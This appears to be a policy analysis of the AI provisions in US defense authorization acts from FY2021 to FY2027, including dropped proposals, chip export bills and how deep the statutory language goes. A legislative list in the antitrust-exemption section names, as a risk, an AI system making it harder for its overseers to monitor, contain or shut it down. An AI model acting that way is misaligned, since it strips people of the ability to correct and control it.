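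Members may also pass a law without reading or supporting every section. MeriTalk reports that the FY2026 compromise text was more than 3,000 pages long and came out on a Sunday night. The House voted the following Wednesday. The year before, the Senate had not passed its own defense bill when negotiations began. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), Senate committee leaders said the negotiations would be based on the committee's bill and a package of 93 amendments. A few members and their staff can therefore shape a statute almost as much as they shape a report, although they need the agreement of their counterparts in the other chamber.

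Textualist judges object to using committee reports to interpret laws because Congress enacts only the text of the statute. They also worry about who writes the reports. In *Exxon Mobil v. Allapattah Services* (2005), the Supreme Court warned that relying on committee reports could let "unelected staffers and lobbyists" use them to get results they could not get through the statutory text. Judges who do consult reports answer that the members who worked on a bill often know best what an unclear phrase was meant to do.

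The dispute over legislative history could affect how courts apply AI law. Section 1513 of the FY2026 act says the security rules for AI contractors must be "narrowly tailored". If a company sued, arguing that the rules went too far, the department might cite a committee report that described the threat of foreign theft in broad terms. A judge who used legislative history could give that passage some weight. A textualist would look at the ordinary meaning of "narrowly tailored" and the rest of the section, including the instruction to weigh the cost of delay.

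Most of the AI provisions are unlikely to lead to lawsuits because they assign tasks to officials and give outsiders few rights to enforce. Their main readers will be the Pentagon's own lawyers and program managers, who have practical reasons to care what a committee wrote. The textualist objection also matters less to a historian than to a judge, who has to decide what the law requires. A committee report is a doubtful guide to that because the full Congress never voted on it. But a historian can use the report as evidence of what the House committee thought about AI agents in May 2026, though not of what Congress thought.

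## Which AI proposals were dropped from the acts, and why?

Congress has so far left out of the defense acts any rule for AI developers in general, as well as a rule on advanced chip sales and an attempt to override state AI laws. Two FY2027 proposals, an antitrust exemption for AI companies and limits on chip exports, were still undecided on 4 December 2026, though the chip limits looked likely to pass.

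| Proposal | Main backers | Furthest point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Senators Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan | Introduced in December 2024 | Died with that Congress |
| GAIN AI Act | Senator Banks | Passed the Senate in its FY2026 bill | Left out of the compromise text |
| Override of state AI laws | White House and House Republican leaders | Late talks on the FY2026 act | Left out of the compromise text |
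| Antitrust exemption | Senators Schiff and Banks | Amendment filed to the Senate's FY2027 bill | Undecided |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Members of both parties | Cleared for the FY2027 compromise text | Undecided, but likely to pass with the NDAA |

### Bills on extreme risks from frontier models

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing extreme risks from frontier models, such as help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear attacks. They and Senator Maggie Hassan turned it into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an office in the Department of Commerce to review the most advanced models. They introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, the day after the Senate agreed to the final FY2025 act and too late to amend it. The bill expired two weeks later, when that Congress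 ended.

Reed chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2024 and King was a member, so the sponsors had access to the defense bill. But the office they proposed would have been in a civilian department and would have supervised companies with no Pentagon contract, which is outside the committee's usual work. The closest provision in the FY2025 act, section 225, requires a Pentagon council to identify models that would be dangerous in an adversary's hands, but it puts no duty on the companies that build them.

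Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a similar approach the next year. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have set up a Department of Energy program to collect data on the likelihood of AI incidents such as loss of control, as PYMNTS (2025) reported on 29 September. By then the House had passed its FY2026 defense bill and the Senate was ten days from passing its own, which left little time to negotiate a new federal program.

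In 2026 the most detailed proposals for regulating developers were separate bills. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, it would bar states for three years from regulating AI model development.

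Trahan was still revising the plan, by then called the FRONTIER Act, in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. It would also add audits for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A bargain between federal duties and state powers would be hard to reach in a defense bill because the two Armed Services Committees oversee neither subject.

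### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks's Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act (GAIN AI Act) would have given American companies the right to buy advanced AI chips before chipmakers could sell them to China. The Senate passed it as part of its FY2026 defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the compromise bill that December.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, led the lobbying against the act with the White House's support, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. The figure comes from a sponsor of the bill, speaking in an angry exchange. Banks also complained that Huang had called the bill detrimental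 to the United States. Eastland confirms that Huang had, though Huang said he did not recall it.

The White House had its own reason to oppose the GAIN AI Act. In the month the act was dropped, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Huang. A rule that put American buyers first could have delayed those sales.

Congress restricted other business with China in the same act. It kept the COINS Act's investment rules and, MeriTalk reported, barred federal agencies from contracting with certain biotechnology companies that have ties to adversary countries. So the GAIN AI Act probably failed because of who opposed it, not because negotiators disliked restrictions on trade with China.

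### Overriding state AI laws

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. In 2025 Republicans tried to use this power to pause state regulation of AI, first in that summer's budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the pause, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

Supporters tried again that November through the defense bill. Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push* describes a public appeal from President Trump and a week of pressure from House Republican leaders. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the final effort. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued for a single federal standard, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A supporter quoted by Semafor warned that start-ups would otherwise face "50 different interpretations of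 AI governance" while China shaped global standards.

Members of both parties opposed the proposal. Reed, by then the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called it a giveaway to large technology companies. Members of the defense committees in both chambers opposed adding it, as did several Republican lawmakers and governors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Unveil Defense Bill Without Spectrum Veto Language, AI Moratorium* (2025). Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was looking for wording that "preserves states' rights", but that "both sides are kind of dug in". Senator Ted Cruz, who had backed the summer attempt, told Fox News that the White House was driving the talks.

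Some of the public objections were about the choice of bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said on 2 December that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the proposal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told Courier Newsroom that there were "more appropriate vehicles", but she also opposed the proposal itself. Scalise supported it and said he was still looking for other places to put it, which suggests that he didn't have the votes. The Senate had to accept the final text, and it had rejected the earlier version almost unanimously five months before.

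Trump instead signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. By June 2026 the Republican effort in Congress had lost momentum, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*, and OpenAI had changed its position. It now wanted Congress to build on existing state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism".

### An antitrust exemption for safety work

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Two AI companies that agreed to postpone their next models because of a shared danger could therefore face a lawsuit. On 13 July 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, filed an amendment with Banks that would protect some agreements of this kind. The text, in the Congressional Record (2026), lists six risks that companies could work on together. In paraphrase, they are that an AI system might:

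- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
- make it much harder for the people responsible for it to monitor, contain or shut it down;
- improve its own abilities, or those of other AI, in a way that creates one of the dangers above;
- end up in the hands of a hostile country that steals or secretly develops it;
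- be open to unauthorized access, including copying of its weights.

The amendment would provide two levels of protection. Companies could share information and help each other on these risks if they acted in good faith and for that purpose alone. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, but only after sending the Attorney General written notice of the risk and the scope of the plan. They would not need approval. If sued, a company would have to prove that it qualified for the exemption.

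A clause against price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would apply to information sharing but not to joint delays. The sponsors may have left joint delays out because an agreement to hold back a product looks much like the conduct the clause forbids. Joint delays would still have to be solely for safety. Another clause would exempt the notices from disclosure, so the public might not learn that companies had agreed to a pause.

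The day after Schiff filed the amendment, the Senate's vote to begin debate on the defense bill failed. He and Banks introduced the idea as a separate bill on 23 July. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, and its list of key provisions does not mention joint delays. It quotes support from Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Heritage Foundation, among others. These groups rarely agree on AI policy, but their support for shared defenses against theft does not necessarily extend to a coordinated pause.

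In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The Senate has not amended its bill, so they can only have secured an agreement to include the exemption. By September the subject was much more controversial. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a narrow waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies questioned whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

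The administration was hostile too. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a request by AI companies for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. "Moat-digging" means protecting established companies from competitors. The criticism was aimed at the companies' request and may not fully apply to the senators' narrower text, but that broad request in the autumn probably made the narrower text harder to defend in the closing negotiations.

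Section 1706 of the House-passed bill would extend through 2035 the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies that share information about cyber threats. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked negotiators to keep the extension. The law would not permit AI companies to agree on a delay.

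### Chip limits after the Nvidia scandal

The three chip bills were under discussion well before Nvidia's troubles in the autumn of 2026. By mid-July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced versions of all three, and Senate leaders had put them in the manager's amendment to the defense bill. According to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), this suggested broad support among senior senators. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the bills as part of the Senate's version, though the Senate had not voted on that amendment. The House-passed bill had no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

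The bills work in different ways:

- **AI OVERWATCH Act.** The House version, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42 to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days' notice of certain export licenses and a chance to block them by joint resolution. The President can veto such a resolution, so this was a weak check. The revised version would ban the sales outright and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers.
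- **Chip Security Act.** The Commerce Department would require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad, to catch smuggling.
- **MATCH Act.** American officials would negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then impose controls on foreign companies directly.

Eastland reports that the sales ban was to last at least 18 months for chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban. Several drafts circulated in November, which may explain the difference.

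Licensing records released on 19 November showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then.

Speaker Mike Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip limits to the defense act. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. The negotiators made few changes, one of which was to let companies such as the Dutch firm ASML keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier draft would have banned that work. Provisions from a fourth measure, the BLADE Act, had also circulated, but Eastland does not list it among the bills Scott cleared.

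A former congressman argues against the bills in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted for a 1998 defense act that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears the same result for chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

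The comparison is fair as a warning, but the MATCH Act is meant to address that problem by limiting China's access to the equipment it needs to make its own chips. The 1998 precedent is most relevant if American allies refuse to cooperate. The former congressman also cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, which called the proposed security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection looks weaker since Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use software that can report the location of Nvidia's chips.

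### What decided the outcomes

White House opposition seems to matter more than its support. The administration helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill but could not get its own preference on state laws into it. In 2026 its officials gave technical advice on the MATCH Act and added the provisions on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act, without endorsing any of the three. The administration does not appear to have blocked them at the stage when, as Eastland notes, it usually lobbies for final changes.

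Industry lobbying had mixed results. Nvidia won in 2025, but some of the richest companies in AI lost the fight over state laws the same month. As of early December 2026, chipmakers had not stopped the export bills. Nvidia's success in 2025 probably depended on President Trump's support. A year later Trump was still helping Huang personally, but he had also repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips.

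The committee in charge of a subject can block a proposal or help it pass. Scott could have stopped the chip bills by refusing his approval, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's lopsided vote in January made it easier for House leaders to accept them. The proposal on state laws had no similar committee support. Complaints from Democratic members or staff that the defense act is the wrong vehicle tend to carry more weight when the committee in charge of the subject has never approved the idea.

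Disagreement between the parties only partly explains why AI proposals were dropped. The GAIN AI Act failed despite support from both parties, and the proposal on state laws divided Republicans. But in 2026 a dispute between the parties over the Iran war and the size of the budget prevented a Senate floor debate, so senators with amendments on any subject had to persuade the negotiators privately.

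Lack of time hurt the broad frontier bills most. When a reporter asked Senator Maria Cantwell in June 2026 whether Congress could pass AI legislation that year, she answered, "It's June." Many Democrats also preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they might have more control over the legislation.

### Do only the Pentagon's duties pass?

Congress has tended to place AI duties on the Pentagon rather than on private developers. Most of the enacted AI sections tell officials to plan, test, report or set standards. But Congress has also declined to impose some duties on the Pentagon, especially those that would restrict its use of AI.

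MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three such bills from 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorization. Schiff's HALO Act would require a named human commander to keep authority over force and would protect whistleblowers. The third is Kirsten Gillibrand's S. 4656. The Senate committee's FY2027 bill addresses some of the same issues in softer wording, but Congress has not enacted any of it.

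The other half of the pattern has two clear exceptions, one of which is contracting. Section 1513 of the FY2026 act makes security rules a condition of selling AI to the Pentagon, so it affects developers directly. The Senate's FY2027 bill would go further with its reporting rules for large AI contractors. Banks and Gillibrand introduced nearly the same rules as a separate bill, S. 5601, on 29 September, perhaps as a fallback in case the defense bill failed. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* cites DefenseScoop's report that the 72-hour notification system grew out of Gillibrand's June bill, which helps explain why the two texts match.

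The other exception is business with foreign adversaries. The COINS Act applies to private investors, and the chip bills would apply to private manufacturers, including companies that sell nothing to the Pentagon. In both cases, members could defend the rule as a way to keep American technology and money from helping China's military.

Proposals that would have helped AI companies were also dropped. Preemption would have freed them from state rules, and the antitrust exemption would have let them cooperate. Congress uses the defense act to regulate companies as Pentagon suppliers or as participants in trade with rival countries, and it leaves their general conduct alone, whether a proposal would restrict or help them.

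This conclusion rests on few cases, and some of the frontier risk bills may have stayed out because their sponsors never seriously tried to attach them. The FY2027 compromise will be a harder test because negotiators have to decide on both the contractor reporting rules and the antitrust exemption. The reporting rules would cover a developer's unreleased models, and the exemption would apply to companies with no Pentagon contract.

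## How fast and how far has the language changed?

Congress first wrote about generative AI in a defense act almost 13 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and first wrote about AGI two years after that. The sections that introduced "potent" models and AGI are among the weakest. They define neither term, provide no money and set no penalty for failure. Some sections that use older terms bind the Pentagon more tightly.

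### The words in the acts

The table shows how often each term appears in the listed sections, excluding headings and program names. For the three earliest acts, it shows only whether the term appears. The foundation model column counts the FY2024 act's wording, "foundational artificial intelligence model".

| Act | Generative AI | Foundation model | Large language model | Frontier | AGI | Text covered |
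|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2021 | No | No | No | No | No | AI provisions, as Stanford HAI summarizes them |
| FY2022 | No | No | No | No | No | Sections 226 and 247, and summaries of the other AI provisions |
| FY2023 | No | No | No | No | No | Section 1554, the Advancing American AI Act, and summaries of the rest |
| FY2024 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Title XV, Subtitle E |
| FY2025 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Title XV, Subtitle D, and sections 225 and 6504 |
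| FY2026 | In the title of section 547 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Sections 1533, 1535 and 6601 |

Congress dropped some AI terms as it adopted new ones. In the FY2024 AI subtitle, which AGORA reproduces, generative AI was the subject of a competition and a strategic plan. The FY2025 AI subtitle did not use the term and referred instead to "large" and "advanced" systems. Congress also dropped the definition of a foundation model.

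Generative AI returned in the FY2026 act as an ordinary tool. *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), from GovWin IQ, a market research service for government contractors, lists section 547, a Navy pilot that uses generative AI to train personnel and test their skills. It also notes that the House's plan for two to 12 generative AI projects did not reach the final act.

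Some wording changed before enactment. The bug bounty bill that Senator Rounds introduced in July 2023 covered "dual-use foundational artificial intelligence models", according to the text from The Lobby News. "Dual-use" usually describes technology with both civilian and military uses. Congress left that term out of the enacted section and narrowed the scope to models that the Pentagon was integrating into its own work.

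### How long the terms took

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | Generative AI in the FY2024 act, 22 December 2023 | 387 days |
| ChatGPT's release | AGI in the FY2026 act, 18 December 2025 | 1,114 days |
| The US-China commission's call for an AGI program, 19 November 2024 | AGI in the FY2026 act | 394 days |
| Senator Rounds's AGI bill, 31 July 2025 | AGI in the FY2026 act | 140 days |

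The lag of 387 days between ChatGPT's release and the FY2024 act is about as short as an annual bill allows. Negotiators were already finishing the FY2023 text when ChatGPT came out, so the next year's act was the first that members could draft with it in mind.

How long Congress took to address AGI depends on the starting point, because researchers had used the term since the early 2000s and the public debate has no clear start date. Congress again acted in the next bill it could have changed after the commission's report, but it passed two defense acts after ChatGPT's release without mentioning AGI in their main AI provisions. The 140-day figure is the least informative, since the Senate committee's bill may already have included the idea when Rounds published his.

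Congress had also legislated on machine-made content before ChatGPT, outside the defense acts. The IOGAN Act of December 2020 directed the National Science Foundation to support research on detecting "manipulated or synthesized content", including the output of generative adversarial networks, which train two models against each other until one produces convincing fakes. The second part of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* quotes the text. The 387 days therefore measure only how long the newer term took to reach a defense act, since Congress already knew about AI fakes.

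### What the published counts measure

Published counts of AI provisions in the FY2026 act range from 20 to 37. Basumallik and colleagues set out to compile the "major" provisions and count "nearly two dozen." The Emerging Technology Observatory counts every section it considers related to AI, 37 in all, including a State Department program to build "a data and AI culture" at embassies and a working group on the companies that make small drones.

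GovWin IQ lists 20 provisions relevant to contractors and says that the act has "nearly triple" the number of AI measures in the FY2025 act. By ETO's method, the rise was much smaller, from 26 sections to 37, or 42 percent. ETO listed 23 entries for FY2025, but one was a subtitle with four sections, which brings the total to 26. Two careful counts could differ this much.

Counts can also differ for a single act. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that "few AI provisions" had made it into the FY2025 text, in which ETO found 26 sections. Axios was comparing the act with what members had sought. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had been working on a year-end AI package, but the deal did not materialize. ETO counted every substantive passage on AI, including those on underwater drones and phone security.

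The first part of the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* provides the longest series. It counts 147 documents in laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, where a document is a whole law or a distinct portion of a longer one that deals with AI. Of these, 111 came from five defense acts, an average of about 22 per act. The FY2023 act has the largest share, and Congress wrote nearly all of that act before ChatGPT existed. The counts are a poor measure of how much any provision requires, because one document can be a whole subtitle and another a single paragraph.

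### Five tests of depth

A better measure of depth is what a provision requires and how long it lasts. The scores below use five tests, with one point for a full pass and half a point for a partial one:

- **Definition.** Congress defined the term that determines what the provision covers.
- **Duty.** Someone must act, and it isn't enough to plan.
- **Money.** Congress authorized a sum for the task.
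- **Consequence.** Something follows if an official, a company or an AI system fails.
- **Duration.** The provision applies for more than two years.

Each of the top six rows shows a section from a different act, chosen to represent what was new that year. The bottom three rows show sections from the latest acts that cover testing or security in more familiar terms.

| Section | Definition | Duty | Money | Consequence | Duration | Total |
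|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2021, 5301: NIST's risk framework | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| FY2022, 247: answers to NSCAI's recommendations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| FY2023, 7225: lists of agencies' AI uses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| FY2024, 1542: bug bounty for foundation models | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| FY2025, 225: models dangerous in an adversary's hands | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| FY2026, 1535: planning for AGI | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1½ |
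| *FY2024, 1544(b): testing process* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *FY2025, 6504: AI Security Center* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| *FY2026, 1533: assessment of AI models* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The oldest provision scores highest. It gave NIST a defined subject, a two-year deadline and authorized sums for its AI work through FY2025, but the duty bound only NIST. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2021), the framework was to be voluntary, and NIST also had to write guidance on sharing data and best practices for the data sets that train AI.

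Several marks are debatable. Section 247 passes the definition test because the commission's recommendations were a closed list. The bug bounty section gets half a point for duty because the CDAO had to design the program but not run it. It gets half a point for duration because only its clause on contracts has no end date. Section 1535 also gets half a point for duration. It ends on 31 December 2027, two years and 13 days after enactment, but its committee was due to start only in April 2026, which leaves 21 months of work.

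Provisions that last longer are not always better. For detailed rules on autonomous weapons, Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset of one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit rules that might become outdated. The case for early review is even stronger for a provision on AGI. Adding money or a consequence to Section 1535 would help more than extending its end date.

The choice of sections also affects the result, since scoring only the lower three rows would show steady, moderate depth. But none of the nine sections passes more than four tests, and only section 1544(b) passes the test on consequences. It requires the Pentagon to stop using a system that fails testing and that it cannot fix. No section penalizes an official who misses a deadline.

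According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1509 of the FY2026 act limits funds for a program to connect the military's command networks until the Secretary delivers a framework for guiding investments and measuring progress. Sections 1533 and 1535, in the same title, have no similar limit. Congress could have held back part of an office's budget until the Steering Committee met or the assessment framework was ready.

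The Observatory's study of the 147 documents found the same pattern on a larger scale. Most order studies or evaluations, support AI work, bring people together or call for further governance documents. Very few set performance requirements, start pilots or create new institutions. About twice as many documents address risks (properties of a system, such as poor security or reliability) as address the resulting harms.

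### What became of earlier orders

The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examined two of these subjects in 2023. In June it reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although many of its offices were already buying it. In December it reported that the department had not formally defined and identified its AI workforce, which made workforce planning difficult.

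Later acts suggest that both problems lasted. In ETO's list, section 221 of the FY2025 act concerns "defining, identifying, and planning" the Pentagon's AI workforce, which is close to the auditors' wording. Two and a half years after the finding on purchases, Congress used section 1533 of the FY2026 act to tell the CDAO to give the whole department guidance on commercial AI models.

The testing process has a similar history. The FY2024 act required one by 20 April 2024, and twenty months later Congress ordered the assessment framework in section 1533. This suggests that the committees still lacked a process that satisfied them. It does not prove that the department ignored the earlier order, because the new one is broader and adds other offices.

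At least one plan that Congress ordered seems to have survived. The FY2023 act required a roadmap for using AI in cyber operations, and section 1542 of the FY2026 act requires yearly reviews of Cyber Command's budget to check AI investments against that roadmap's milestones. Congress probably would not have written this unless the Pentagon had produced milestones. A plan with dates gave the committees something to enforce later, which may be the most useful thing a planning requirement can do.

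### The 2027 and 2028 deadlines

Congress has given the Pentagon more time as AI development has sped up. The FY2024 act allowed 120 days for the testing process, while the FY2026 act allows 530 days for the assessment framework and 744 days for the assessments. Basumallik and colleagues criticize the longer periods, but the 120-day deadline didn't resolve the issue either.

If the department adopted a commercial model in January 2026 and its developer released a successor every four months, the model would be four versions behind when the framework is due in June 2027 and at least five behind by the January 2028 deadline for assessments. Four months is a conservative assumption for the leading companies. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Americans for Responsible Innovation described as arriving "with visions of impending upheaval", came out in spring 2026, more than a year before the framework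 is due.

A late assessment would still be useful if it applied to the version the department was then using. The text of section 1533 in AGORA requires the Secretary to assess all major AI systems by 1 January 2028 but does not require a new assessment when a vendor replaces the model inside a system. If a vendor made such a change in February 2028, the department could keep the old result. The team could close this gap by making its framework apply to each new version. It could also publish interim tests before June 2027.

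Several provisions also end, or can end, in the same few weeks:

- From 23 December 2027, the NSA's director may close the AI Security Center, and the text in AGORA does not require anyone to replace it.
- In the same month, the contract rules, pilots and inventories from the FY2023 act reach the end of their five years.
- On 31 December 2027, the AI Futures Steering Committee ends.
- On 1 January 2028, the assessments of major AI systems are due.

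The committee that plans for AGI will end one day before the department's deadline for assessing the AI it already uses. Unless the department finishes early, the committee can't learn from the results. Extending the committee briefly would fix this, and the FY2028 act would be the last regular chance to do so.

### Three explanations

One explanation for the new language is that Congress changed its mind about AI. The best evidence is that its focus shifted from flaws in the Pentagon's own software to models that are dangerous in themselves. That shift began with section 225 of the FY2025 act (text in AGORA) and continued with sections 1513, 1535 and 6601 of the FY2026 act. Kraus also interprets the FY2026 act as Congress looking ahead to the risks and opportunities of future AI.

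Although model weights are a new kind of secret, the change fits the defense committees' long-standing concern about stolen secrets, which weakens this evidence somewhat. The Observatory found that security was the risk the 147 documents addressed most often, and that more than half of the documents on security dealt with cybersecurity. A broader change of view would also have produced duties on accidents and loss of control, and these remain few and mild.

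A different explanation is that only the words are new, and the agenda still centers on faster adoption and competition with China. Kraus's own article offers support for this. It discusses ten sections of the FY2026 act under innovation and adoption, eight under safety and oversight, and four measures under separating American technology from China, counting one section twice. The adoption list includes logistics, financial audits and robots in munitions factories. Section 1007, on using AI to audit the Pentagon's accounts, appears in both the FY2025 and FY2026 acts with the same number and nearly the same title.

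Funding and penalties also support this explanation. Congress authorized no money for AGI planning but $150 million a year for the COINS Act, about nine times what the Treasury had requested in early 2024 to start such a program. According to the Observatory, the COINS Act also provides for civil penalties and lets the government order investors to sell unlawful stakes. The act would pass the tests of duty, money and consequence, while none of the nine scored sections passes all three.

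Eight sections on safety and oversight are too many to dismiss as symbolic. Congress could have promoted AI adoption without requiring guardrails, notices about autonomous weapons or rules against tampering. Oversight can also help adoption, because commanders will be slow to rely on untested AI.

The remaining explanation is that a few members and advocacy groups wrote most of the new language and the rest of Congress accepted it. Rounds introduced both the bug bounty bill and the AGI bill, and large parts of each became law. Americans for Responsible Innovation says it played a part in sections 1513, 1533 and 1535. In the 2026 round, With Honor listed its two AGI proposals under "Other National Security Matters", after an item about an advisory council on fiscal capacity, so AGI proposals had spread beyond groups that work only on AI.

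Groups have a reason to overstate their influence, and several often support the same section. *CAIP Applauds Passage of NDAA*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group focused on AI risk, welcomed the FY2024 bug bounty and watermarking competition as "creative approaches". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* lists AI under the heading "American Leadership". Both documents show that a group liked the result, which is weaker evidence of influence than matching text. Section 1535 does match text in Rounds's bill, so this explanation is strongest for AGI.

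Advocates also adapt to what the committees want to hear. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors oversight, criticized the House's FY2027 bill in *NDAA AI Provisions Fall Short of Building an AI-Forward War Department* (2026), a title that uses the language of adoption. If a safety-minded group has to argue this way, advocates still need to present new ideas in terms of the older agenda to get them into the bill.

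These explanations are compatible, but they predict different outcomes. Language that a few people inserted should fade when they lose interest or the provision expires, whereas a change that the committees have absorbed should lead to further legislation. The watermarking competition's authority lapsed at the end of 2025, and the FY2024 definition of a foundation model does not recur in the main AI provisions of the next two acts. By contrast, Congress expanded the AI Security Center's duties within a year of creating them in law, as the amendment in AGORA shows, and it has added to its oversight of autonomous weapons in three consecutive acts.

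By this measure, concern about the theft of AI models has taken hold, but it is too early to tell whether interest in AGI has. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* argued that much remained to be done about advanced AI, and Congress added the AGI planning duty the next year. Neither FY2027 bill appears to extend it. The new Congress that receives the committee's report in January 2027 will have one defense bill in which to renew the duty before it expires.
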